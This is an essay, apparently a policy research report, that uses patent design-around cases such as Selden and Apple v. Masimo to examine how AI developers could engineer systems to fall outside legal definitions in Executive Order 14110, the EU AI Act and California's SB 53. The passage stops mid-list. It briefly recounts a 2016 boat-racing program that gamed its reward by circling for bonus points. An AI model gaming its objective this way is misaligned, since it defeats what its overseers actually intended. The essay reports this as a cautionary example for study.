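# How easily narrow legal definitions of dangerous AI capabilities can be engineered around: evidence from patent law

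## What patent claims and legal definitions of AI have in common

Any law that puts duties on the developers of advanced AI must define which systems the duties apply to. Lawmakers usually want to cover a small group of systems that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control, while leaving ordinary software alone. But they have to write the definition before most of the systems in that group exist. A developer who wants to avoid the duties can then change a system just enough to fall outside the definition while keeping most of what the system can do.

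A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. For well over a century, competitors have studied patents to find a product that does the same job without infringing, which patent lawyers call a design-around. Courts have decided case by case which attempts succeed. Lawmakers who write AI definitions have no comparable record of their own, so it is worth asking how much of the patent record applies to those definitions.

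### What a patent claim does

A patent describes an invention and ends with one or more numbered sentences called claims. Gerald Mossinghoff, in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Key Patent Law Doctrine*, calls the claims "the legal definition of the invention". The owner's right extends to what the claims cover, not to everything in the description.

The patent in *Nautilus v. Biosig Instruments* (2014), a US Supreme Court case about a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines, is an example of how a claim is written. The inventor, Gregory Lekhtman, wanted the monitor to ignore electrical noise from the user's muscles. Muscle signals have the same polarity at both hands and heart signals have opposite polarity, so subtracting one hand's signal from the other's cancels the noise and keeps the heartbeat. Claim 1 therefore lists, among other things, a cylindrical bar with a display, circuitry that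 includes a difference amplifier (the part that subtracts), and a "live" and a "common" electrode on each half of the bar, "in spaced relationship with each other".

Each required feature is an element. Anyone who makes, uses or sells a monitor with every element, without the owner's permission, infringes the claim. A monitor that lacks even one element is outside the claim's literal scope, which is what the claim covers as written. If a rival found a way to remove the muscle noise without a difference amplifier, its monitor would do the same job for the same customers without literally infringing the claim. This is called a design-around. Courts can sometimes still find infringement under the doctrine of equivalents, if the product differs only insubstantially from the claimed one.

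Early US patents did not need claims. According to Yumi Oda's summary of the legal scholar Daryl Lim's work, judges at that time asked whether a rival device had taken the "essence" of the invention. Congress began to require claims in 1836, and by 1870 inventors were writing claims that marked the exact outer boundary of what they owned. Judges then focused on the claims' literal wording.

That boundary is published to give notice of what the patent covers. Root (2017), in *Definiteness and Patent Drafting*, quotes the Supreme Court's 1938 explanation that a patent's limits must be known to protect the owner, to encourage other inventors, and to assure the public that the invention will eventually pass to it. In *Nautilus*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous Court that claims must inform skilled readers of their scope "with reasonable certainty". She thought the lower court's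 test, which tolerated any claim that was not "insolubly ambiguous", was too lax because competitors keep away from a "zone of uncertainty" around a vague claim. She granted, however, that absolute precision is impossible. Varadarajan, in *Of Fences and Definite Patent Boundaries*, observes that commentators routinely complain that claims give poor notice in practice.

A clear boundary also shows competitors what they can do without infringing. In *Festo* (2002), as the case-law site IPPT (2023) summarises it, the Supreme Court acknowledged that an inventor who discloses an invention instead of exploiting it in secret runs the risk that others will try to exploit the limits of the patent's language. Oda counts this as a benefit because later inventors who design around a claim create new inventions, which the US Constitution's patent clause was meant to encourage.

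### How developers build and run a large AI model

Most legal definitions of advanced AI refer to some step in making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these steps. A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, a kind of parameter, and training adjusts them.

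Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data. The model learns to predict text and picks up broad knowledge in the process. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. The reward can reflect human preferences or, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics or programming, come from checking the answer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the largest models, people write it as a power of ten, such as 10²⁶.

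A trained model also uses computation each time it runs, and this is inference compute. Reasoning systems use a lot of it, since they work through many intermediate steps before giving an answer. Two further techniques matter for anyone writing a definition:

- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward, but it spreads advanced capabilities cheaply, even from models whose developers keep the weights private.
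- A scaffold is the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it act on tasks. With a web browser, a memory and code that prompts it to plan, a model that could only answer questions becomes an agent that carries out projects.

The same model can be part of two products with quite different abilities, so the expert report distinguishes models from systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, filters and web access. The report also finds that since early 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from inference, and less from larger pretraining runs. A drafter who ties a definition to one stage is assuming that the dangerous capability will keep arising at that stage.

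### Three ways to write the definition

An enumerated definition lists technical features that a system must have. It works like a patent claim, element by element, and might read: *"Covered model" means a model trained on broad data, mainly by self-supervision, with at least ten billion parameters.* (Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels.)

A proxy threshold replaces the capability with a number regulators can measure, as in *"Covered model" means a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.* *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to anything above a set value of some quantity. Training compute has been the usual choice in AI policy, including in the European Union's AI Act.

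A functional definition states what a system can do, whatever its makers built it from: *"Covered model" means a model that can substantially help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon.*

Real definitions mix these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by a list of technical features and a functional clause about tasks that pose a serious risk to security. For reporting duties, it added a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to last until the Department of Commerce wrote a replacement. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compares the options. The compute figure is objective, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and definitions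 that stack proxies tend to drift away from their purpose. A functional definition avoids this drift, but nobody can test a capability until the model exists, which makes it hard to regulate training, and the tests are much less reliable than a count of operations.

### Rules that miss their purpose

Lawmakers had this difficulty long before AI. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives it a name borrowed from machine learning. Governance misspecification occurs when lawmakers write a rule around a stand-in for what they care about, and the stand-in fails to track it. In a machine learning example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting that a high score would mean a fast race. The program learned to score more by circling in one spot and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

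A rule can fail in two ways, a distinction the paper takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. An under-inclusive rule misses cases its makers meant to catch, and an over-inclusive rule catches cases they did not. If a park bans vehicles to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive because it shuts out vehicles that emit none. If the aim is to stop loud music, the ban is under-inclusive because most speakers are not in vehicles. Some mismatch between a rule and its aim is worth accepting. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely.

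The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is the paper's clearest case of under-inclusion. Congress wanted to settle a long dispute over home taping by letting consumers copy music freely and adding a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Legislators assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be common in homes, and they wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices", meaning devices able to copy "digital musical recordings". But their definition of "digital musical recordings" excluded anything stored on an object that also holds computer programs, which excludes music on any hard drive.

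Digital tape recorders never caught on, but MP3 players did. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover it because the Rio copied files only from a computer's hard drive. The judges conceded that any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer on its way to the device, and that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". They ruled that way anyway because the record companies' alternative readings contradicted the Act's plain words. Congress had tied its rule to one machine, and by the end of the 1990s the rule had little practical effect.

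How far this counts as failure depends on what Congress intended. The paper takes that purpose from a Senate report, where the stated aim was to prevent serial digital copying. Someone who thinks Congress meant to leave computers alone could argue that the exclusion worked as intended. The Rio case and the paper's other examples illustrate how a definition can fail, but its researchers note that they have not measured how often rules outside emerging technology fail in the same way.

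### How far the comparison goes

Patent claims and legal definitions of AI both set a boundary in words, which a court or agency later applies to products that did not exist when the words were written. The wording must be public and reasonably precise so that honest firms can tell which side of the boundary they are on. The readers who care most are highly skilled engineers and lawyers at firms that may have a great deal of money at stake. They look for the smallest change that puts a product outside the boundary, because it is the cheapest.

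People look for ways around other public rules too. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviets then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit. This put them outside the ban as the parties understood it, until a 1979 agreement named such weapons. Something similar happens with AI benchmarks. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes whole development pipelines organised around public tests and safety audits, and argues that the usual remedy, replacing each test with a better one when it stops working, keeps regulators always catching up. The paper is about measurement rather than statutes, but it is relevant to legal definitions that use proxy thresholds, because those thresholds are also measurements.

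A legal definition can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. Nothing in the paper's account suggests that the Rio's maker chose the hard drive to avoid a royalty. The effect on the public is much the same whether someone engineers around a definition or the technology changes.

Patents and AI safety laws serve different purposes, though, so design-arounds have different consequences. A patent protects a private owner, who loses sales when a competitor finds another route, while the public gains a second product. A law on dangerous AI protects the public, and a system built to fall just outside its definition may still be dangerous. A rate of successful design-arounds that patent law tolerates, or even welcomes, could therefore be intolerable in a safety law. A developer who actually removes the dangerous capability has fulfilled the law's purpose, and that should not count as evasion.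 Patents also expire, after which anyone may use the invention, but the risk from a dangerous system has no set end date.

Patent claims and legal definitions also differ in who writes them. Applicants draft their own claims, and according to the law firm McDermott, the Supreme Court noted in *Nautilus* that they have powerful incentives to make those claims ambiguous. Legislators may leave a phrase vague to get a bill passed, but they do not make money from the vagueness as a patent holder can.

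The practice in patent law of looking beyond a claim's literal words is harder to copy in a safety law, which may carry criminal penalties. Patent infringement in the United States is a civil matter, but judges have good reason to be wary of stretching a crime beyond its words. The misspecification paper's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it could make sharing a password with a partner or checking social media at work an offence, and prosecutors did charge people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy. Courts eventually narrowed the law, and one warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

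A legislature can amend a definition whenever it has the votes, or delegate the task to an agency, whereas a patent owner can change granted claims only through a few limited procedures. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an agency following the ordinary US procedure takes several months to several years to move from a proposed rule to a final one, though it can skip steps for good cause.

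## How competitors avoid a patent claim that lists its elements

A patent's claims define what it covers, and the owner can rarely rewrite them once the patent is granted, so competitors have a fixed text to work from. They look for one element that their product can omit, or include in a form the wording does not cover.

### The all-elements rule

US courts decide whether a product infringes in two steps. A judge first settles what the words of the claim mean, and the court then checks the product for each element of the claim. U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which stops banned goods at the border, restated both steps in its *Internal Advice Request; U.S. International Trade Commission; Limited Exclusion Order* (2025). Lawyers call the requirement that every element be present the all-elements rule. The rule also limits the doctrine of equivalents, because a court must find a close substitute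 for each missing element, not for the product as a whole.

The patents behind a long dispute between Apple and Masimo, a Californian maker of medical monitors, are a good example to work through. They cover devices that a person wears to measure the oxygen in the blood. Such a device shines light into the skin, measures how much comes back, and works out the oxygen level from what the tissue absorbed. Claim 19 of one patent, which judges treated as representative in the Federal Circuit's *Apple Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2026), requires a "user-worn device" with these parts:

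- several light emitters, each with at least two light-emitting diodes (LEDs);
- four photodiodes, which are light detectors, placed to receive the light after it has passed through the user's tissue;
- a convex bump with a separate opening over each photodiode, lined with opaque material to keep out stray light;
- transparent material in each opening;
- one or more processors that take signals from the photodiodes and output measurements "indicative of the oxygen saturation of the user".

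Three more claims build on this one. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Ruling Request; U.S. International Trade Commission; Limited Exclusion Order* (2025) reproduces them in order.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 19 | The parts listed above |
| 20 | Everything in claim 19, plus a thermistor (a temperature sensor) |
| 21 | Everything in claim 20, plus processors that adjust the device in response to the temperature |
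| 22 | Everything in claim 21, plus at least four emitters with at least three LEDs each |

A watch that has every element of claim 19 but no thermistor infringes claim 19 and none of the others. If its maker adds a thermistor that the processors ignore, the watch also infringes claim 20, but not claim 21.

A patent claim that lists its elements literally covers only products that have all of them. Adding an element can therefore narrow the claim's literal coverage but never broaden it, and a competitor can avoid that coverage by leaving out any one element.

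So the length of a claim matters less than how easily a competitor can do without its most dispensable element. Measuring blood oxygen with light requires a light detector, so no rival optical sensor can avoid a claim by omitting "a detector." If the claim requires four detectors, a rival could avoid it by using three, provided three would work nearly as well. Claim 28 of the same patent is much longer than claim 19 and lists a strap, a touch-screen display, a wireless link and a storage device. A sensor that stuck to the skin with adhesive would fall outside its literal scope because it has no strap.

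Owners accept this because a claim also has to be new. A short claim covers more competitors, but it is also more likely to cover something already built, in which case a court will strike it down. Owners usually write several claims of different widths, hoping that at least one is wide enough to matter and narrow enough to survive. A patent on the automobile shows what can happen when the wide claim does not survive.

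### The Selden patent

George Selden applied for a patent on a "road locomotive" in 1879 and obtained it in 1895, after using every delay the rules allowed. By then other inventors had developed the automobile independently. A trial judge nevertheless read Selden's first claim as covering every commercially successful car that ran on petroleum vapour. The defendants appealed, and in *Columbia Motor Car Co. v. C. A. Duerr & Co* (1911), Judge Noyes of the Second Circuit broke the claim into its elements.

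Noyes counted six elements: a vehicle with running gear and steering, an engine, a fuel tank, a power shaft that turns faster than the driving wheel, a clutch, and a body for people or goods. The defendants conceded that their cars had five of them. The case therefore depended on the meaning of one phrase, "a liquid hydrocarbon gas engine of the compression type".

Two engines fitted that phrase in 1879, and both compress the fuel before burning it. In the Brayton engine, which came into use about 1873, the fuel mixture burns gradually as it enters the cylinder, pushing the piston steadily, much as steam does. The slightly newer Otto engine compresses the whole mixture inside the cylinder and ignites it all at once, so a series of timed explosions drives the piston. The defendants' cars had improved Otto engines.

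The cars therefore had all six elements as the claim literally described them. Selden had even written that "any form" of compression engine could be used. Noyes agreed that if the claim could validly be read that broadly, the Otto engine "would unquestionably have infringed".

Noyes held that the claim was too broad to be valid. Every element was old, and Brayton had already combined them. Before 1878 Brayton had driven several boats with his engine, and about 1874 he had used it to run a street car with passengers on a half-mile track near Providence. Choosing a known engine for one more kind of vehicle was not an invention. But Noyes was reluctant to cancel the claim, so he interpreted it as covering only what he thought Selden had contributed, a Brayton engine rebuilt to be lighter, smaller and faster.

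The patent's owners proposed a reading in between, in which the claim would cover any compression engine that somebody had adapted for use on the road. Noyes refused, writing, "A patent is granted for solving a problem, not for stating one." The patent did not explain how to adapt an Otto engine, and a reader would not know which engines counted or what changes they needed.

The remaining question was whether the Otto engine was equivalent to the narrowed element. Noyes thought most of the differences, taken singly, would not have prevented equivalence. He considered a carburettor equivalent to the simpler passage in which Selden's engine vaporised its fuel, and he would have had little difficulty treating a two-stroke explosion engine as equivalent to a four-stroke one. But he decided that the difference between slow burning and explosion did prevent equivalence because it changed how the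 engine worked, even though an engineer could turn one type into the other by removing a gas bypass, retiming the valves and timing the ignition. He found no infringement, and said that Selden had chosen the wrong engine and that the court could not choose again for him.

The carmakers avoided the claim without designing around it. Daimler and Benz in Europe, and Duryea, Olds and Ford in the United States, picked the Otto engine for their first cars. Noyes pointed out that they could have borrowed nothing from a patent that did not issue until 1895, and for the same reason they had nothing to evade when they started. The Brayton engine had practically disappeared from the market by 1889. The claim, as the court narrowed it, was tied to the leading engine of 1879, and engineers had switched to a different one. Much the same happened when Congress wrote a law around digital tape recorders and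 the MP3 player followed.

The court narrowed Selden's claim because of what earlier inventors had already done, but no such rule binds a legislature. It can write "any compression engine" into a statute if it is willing to regulate all of them. An AI statute therefore need not be as narrow as a patent claim, and the pressure to narrow it comes from the wish to leave ordinary software alone. Noyes's objection to the middle proposal, however, also applies to legislation. "Any engine that someone has adapted for the road" names a result and leaves the reader to find out which machines achieve it, and a law that defines AI systems by what they can do faces the same objection.

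### Apple moves a calculation to the phone

Apple designed around Masimo's patents in the full sense, by changing an existing product in response to a ruling. In September 2020 Apple launched a watch that estimates the wearer's blood oxygen. Nine months later Masimo complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission, an agency that can ban imports that infringe US patents. Apple did not deny that the watch had emitters, photodiodes and processors that calculated oxygen levels. Its defence on infringement depended on the meaning of the words "over", "openings" and "through holes", and the Commission's judge rejected its readings. In October 2023 the Commission barred watches that infringed any of five claims in two patents.

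After losing on the meaning of the words, Apple changed the watch. On October 27, 2023, one day after the order, it asked Customs to clear a version whose blood-oxygen feature stopped working once the owner paired the watch with an iPhone. Masimo objected that an owner could restore the feature by jailbreaking the phone (removing Apple's restrictions on its software) and installing a third-party program. Customs cleared the watch anyway in January 2024, because the products as Apple made them "cannot infringe without modification".

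That redesign escaped the ban by removing the feature. To restore it, Apple brought Customs a second redesign in March 2024. The new watch still shines red and infrared light into the wrist, detects it with four photodetectors and produces a pulse waveform for each colour. It then sends the waveforms to the iPhone, which computes the oxygen level by comparing them. In a brief to the Federal Circuit, the U.S. International Trade Commission (2025) described the watch as having the same processors and hardware as the original, with only the final calculation moved.

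The disputed element was the "user-worn device". All the claims require the processors that produce the oxygen measurement to be inside something the user wears. Apple argued that a watch and a phone working together are two devices, so they are not the single device the claims describe. Five decisions in fifteen months settled whether Apple was right and whether the original ban would survive.

| Date | Who decided | What they decided |
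|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2025 | Customs | The ban covers the second redesign |
| August 1, 2025 | Customs | The same watch, imported without a phone, does not infringe |
| March 18, 2026 | A judge at the Trade Commission | The watch does not infringe, alone or paired with an iPhone |
| March 19, 2026 | Federal Circuit | The ban on the original watch stands |
| April 17, 2026 | Trade Commission | The judge's finding on the redesign stands, and the case is over |

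Customs reversed itself without any change to the product. In January 2025 it had found infringement only when it considered the watch together with the phone. Apple then imported five watches through Chicago with no phones in the shipment, so Customs had to rule on the watches alone. Masimo, which had no part in that proceeding, sued the agency and in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) accused Customs of letting Apple bypass the ban through a one-sided process.

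Masimo got its hearing at the Trade Commission, but lost there too. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Recommended Determination on Modification and Enforcement Initial Determination* (2026), Judge Monica Bhattacharyya found that the replacement watch did not infringe, either alone or with an iPhone "once paired in the United States". The second finding disposed of the argument that Apple was inducing its customers to infringe. The Commission declined to review her decision and closed the matter in *Certain Light-Based Physiological Measurement Devices and Components Thereof* (2026). The ban on the original watch survived on appeal, but the replacement may enter the country. A few weeks earlier, the law firm Mintz had pointed out in *Federal Circuit Affirms ITC Exclusion Order Against Apple Watch* (2026) that such an outcome would effectively neutralise the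 ban.

The result was not obvious from the text. Claim 19 requires processors that output measurements "indicative of" oxygen saturation. The two waveforms arguably meet this requirement, since the phone needs nothing else from the worn device to compute the number. Claim 28 is stricter and requires the worn device itself to calculate the measurement and display an indication of it on its screen. The judge's notice deals only with the other four claims, so even the looser wording of claim 19 did not help Masimo.

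Apple divided the work between two devices because the claims described a single device containing every element. Little else changed, since the sensors stayed on the wrist and the user still got the reading. A statute that requires one "model" to have every listed feature is open to the same workaround wherever a scaffold or a second model could take over one of those features.

Apple's first redesign raises a separate problem, because Customs judged the watch as sold and disregarded what a determined owner might do to it afterwards. That rule is sensible when only a patent owner stands to lose, since few customers will jailbreak a phone to get an oxygen reading. It would be a poor one for a system that could help someone make a weapon, because the person to worry about is the one who would modify it. A drafter who wants to credit developers for disabling a dangerous capability has to say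 how hard the capability must be to restore.

### What these disputes say about ease

Apple's second redesign appears to have been easy to engineer. It kept the hardware, and Apple had a version to show Customs five months after the ban. It is slightly less convenient for the user, because the paired iPhone evaluates the readings and displays the result in its Health app (ip fray, 2025).

Customs took more than nine months to refuse Apple's redesign and about seven more to admit it. From early 2024 until August 2025, Apple could import only watches with the blood-oxygen feature turned off. Apple spent most of that time waiting for rulings. The ban remained effective during the wait because a redesigned watch could not enter the country until it was cleared.

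The burden of proof also favoured Masimo at that stage. In ordinary US litigation, the patent owner must prove infringement. U.S. Customs and Border Protection explained that once an import ban is in place, the Commission's longstanding practice is to make the would-be importer prove that its goods do not infringe. Apple met that burden in August 2025. A safety law could copy both features by requiring clearance before release and making the developer show that its changed system falls outside the definition. These rules would delay the release of changed systems and settle doubtful cases in the public's favour, but they would not help once the agency agrees that the definition does not cover the new system.

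A redesign also avoids infringement only from the day it ships. In a separate case over another Masimo patent, since expired, a jury awarded $634 million against Apple in late 2025 for a feature of its watches. A federal judge later added $184 million in interest, as Law360 reported in *Masimo's $634M Apple IP Win Boosted By $184M In Interest*. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, in Bloomberg Law's *Masimo's Twin Wins Over Apple Boost Leverage in Watch-Tech War* (2025), thought the sums probably mattered less than the threat to the watch's features. If he is right, Apple responded mainly to the prospect of losing a feature, and a large AI developer might well treat a fine as a cost of business in the same way.

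Two court cases can't establish a success rate, and one of them, the Selden case, did not involve a redesign. Disputes reach judgment when a lot of money is at stake and both sides think they might win, so court cases leave out the clear successes and failures. A competitor who finds a clean way around a claim may never hear from the patent owner, and that success leaves no court record. A competitor who looks for a way around and finds none takes a licence, drops the product or never starts, which also leaves no court record.

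Apple could move a calculation from the watch to the phone because the two devices already communicate and software is easy to change. An engine maker in 1900 who wanted to avoid the Otto type would have had to give up the better engine. A claim that names a particular ingredient or mechanism is hard to avoid when the useful effect depends on it, and easier to avoid when several interchangeable parts can each do the job. AI systems look more like the watch, because much of what they do depends on software that a developer can rearrange, but a capability that came from only one kind of training would be more like the engine.

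### Whether design-arounds are a failure at all

Many patent lawyers would object to the word "leaks" because they see design-arounds as part of what patents are for, since the published claim tells later inventors where they are free to work. The Second Circuit applied this argument in the Selden case. Judge Noyes wrote that if making the Otto engine fit for a light vehicle took real invention, the first person to do it would deserve a patent on the result. If Selden's claim reached that far, Selden would have "pre-empted the field" in a type of engine he had neither chosen nor improved. Noyes thought the public had gained nothing from Selden's patent, because others had taught everything in it before it appeared.

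The argument is strong for the automobile and weaker for the watch. The Otto engine was a better machine, and a rule that let Selden's patent cover it would have made a whole industry pay for an idea it had not used. Apple's redesign performed the same blood-oxygen measurement on a different processor. The method was no better, and the change had value mainly because of where the claim's boundary happened to fall. Buyers could again get the feature from Apple, which helped competition, but that is hard to describe as the kind of new invention that the patent system exists to encourage.

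## AI definitions that list technical features, and the changes that escape them

Lawyers in a patent infringement case draw up a claim chart, a table that matches each element of the claim to a part of the product. The patent owner tries to fill every row, while the rival looks for a row it can leave empty. Lawyers can chart a legal definition of AI in the same way.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" with five elements joined by "and", so a model had to have all five to meet the definition (Federal Register, 2023).

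| Element | Where a developer's lawyer would look |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | The order does not define "broad". A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences probably lacks this element. |
| "Generally uses self-supervision" | "Generally" allows for some training with labels or rewards, but the order gives no share. |
| "At least tens of billions of parameters" | Five billion is too few. Twelve billion depends on how a court reads "tens". |
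| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | A specialised model may lack this element. |
| High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Somebody has to decide what counts as high, and test for it. |

The last element was a broad functional clause. It covered a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, even if the developer released it with safeguards to keep users from reaching it. Customs took the opposite approach to Apple's first redesign, which it judged in the form in which it was sold.

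But however broad that clause was, a model that lacked any of the other four elements fell outside the definition. A model with five billion parameters that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, for example, would have been excluded. The drafters used "and" to join the danger they cared about to a guess at a dangerous model's technical features, so the guess could only exclude models.

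The order's drafters seem to have noticed part of the problem. The order's temporary compute threshold for reporting duties was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a model has narrow training data and few uses, so it probably fails two of the definition's five elements, but the temporary rule still covered it.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so there was little time to dispute how many "tens" meant. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, does not list technical features. Instead, agencies use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model," and companies take part voluntarily.

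A drafter can keep the feature list and make the definition harder to escape by changing how the elements are joined. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May version covered a model above a compute threshold *or* one that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as such a model. The final version covered a model above the threshold *and* costing more than $100 million to train. In patent terms, the "or" works like a second independent claim, so a developer has to avoid both. The cost minimum is another element in a single claim, and it becomes easier to avoid as computing gets cheaper.

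### The European list and what replaced it

The European Union also started with a list, but its definition required only one of the listed techniques. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), defined an AI system as software made with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, for objectives set by humans. Annex I listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation.

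Each entry added to a list like this widens the definition, whereas each element added to a patent claim narrows it. A developer could escape Annex I only by avoiding every entry, which no maker of a language model could do because the first entry covered all kinds of machine learning. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, report that the main criticism of the list was that "statistical approaches" describes a great deal of ordinary software. Other critics they cite worried that the list would miss techniques not yet invented, and doubted that officials could update the annex fast enough.

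The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first tried to repair the list. Their November 2021 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), required a system to work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", which they hoped would keep out traditional software. The draft also required the Commission to consider every 24 months whether the annex needed changing. A year later, the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) dropped the statistical group and limited the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

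The final Act has no list in its definition, though one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) still mentions those two groups as examples. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the new definition, Article 3(1), into seven elements, and a claim chart of them gives a developer very little to work with:

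- The system must be machine-based, which to the Commission includes quantum and even biological computers.
- It must have some autonomy, and a system has enough if it produces an output that no human specified exactly.
- It "may" adapt after deployment, so a system that never adapts still qualifies.
- Its objectives may be explicit or implicit.
- It must infer from its input how to generate outputs.
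- Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the list is open.
- The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

Ordinary software meets most of the seven elements in Article 3(1). Poretschkin and Naeven follow the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in treating inference as the one element that separates AI from other programs, and the Commission calls it indispensable. The definition therefore works like a patent claim with a single element. A developer can't escape it by replacing one neural-network design with another, because both infer.

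The doubtful cases are simple statistical models. Credit scoring matters most among them because the Act lists it as a high-risk use. A lender's scorecard gives points for facts about the applicant. In Poretschkin and Naeven's example, an income above 10,000 a month adds five points and two or more late payments subtract 29. Lenders commonly set such points with logistic regression, an old statistical method that fits a formula of fixed shape to past data. Poretschkin and Naeven decide whether a system like this "infers" by grading how much the data shape it. At level 0, people write every rule. At level 1, people fix the form of the calculation and the data supply only the numbers, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, the data determine which prepared options are used. At level 3, the data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At level 4, they also determine the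 features the model works with, as in a large language model.

The Act does not specify at which level inference begins. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate logistic regression from the definition, on the ground that such models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Yet the Act's recital describes the capacity to infer as transcending basic data processing, so the guidelines contradict the text they interpret. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until then, a lender whose experts choose the variables and income bands by hand has a fair argument that its scorecard is not AI, and a stronger one than a lender that lets software choose them. Both lenders could give applicants the same answer. Poretschkin and Naeven find that this kind of human involvement can change a system's level, and they conclude that regulators should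 look at the whole workflow, not only the final formula.

The maker of a large language model cannot make that argument. The EU could also keep Article 3(1) broad because the definition imposes almost nothing by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act. The heavier duties depend on separate definitions of high-risk uses and general-purpose models, so a developer trying to avoid those duties would focus on those definitions.

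### California's "foundation model"

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, imposes its duties on developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models above a training-compute threshold. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition omits self-supervision and parameter count, the two elements of Biden's order that described how a model was built.

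Generality is hard to give up because it is much of what customers pay for. In this it is more like the light detector in Masimo's claim than the strap. But a developer that does not need generality can easily avoid the definition. A company that trained a large model only on virology, or only to find flaws in software, could argue that its data were not broad and that it never designed the model for general output. The word "designed" also helps the company because it makes the developer's purpose relevant, and the best evidence of that purpose is the developer's own paperwork. A specialized model like this might be more dangerous in its field than a general one.

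The Legislature may have accepted that gap. In its findings, it describes a law aimed at the frontier that spares smaller companies, and concedes that models behind the frontier may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement does not cover "foundation model".

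### A narrow definition, element by element

None of these laws names a particular design of neural network. A drafter who wanted more certainty might, so it is worth testing a definition that does:

*"Covered model" means a transformer with at least 100 billion parameters, trained by gradient descent on text.*

A transformer is the standard design for language models. Its attention layers compare each word in a passage with the others. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A computer repeatedly measures the model's error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. By 2026, developers had made five kinds of change for their own reasons, and these show how well the elements still cover systems that have changed.

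Hybrid state-space models replace some of a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers. The number of comparisons in an attention layer grows with the square of the passage's length, while a state-space layer reads the passage in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 replaced most of their attention layers this way. They were about as accurate as ordinary transformers of similar size and ran faster. A network with no attention layers is plainly not a "transformer", but a court would have to decide whether a network with a few left still is.

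*Diffusion language models.* Most language models write from left to right, a word or part of a word at a time. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. LLaDA, a 2025 diffusion model with eight billion parameters, performed about as well as a conventional model of the same size. Its network is a transformer, so a larger version would meet every element of the sample definition, but it would fall outside a definition limited to models trained "to predict the next word".

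Mixture-of-experts models divide some layers into many sub-networks and send each word through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each word. The sample definition, read naturally, counts all 671 billion. A definition that counted only "active parameters" would have excluded the model, even though it was among the strongest open models of its time.

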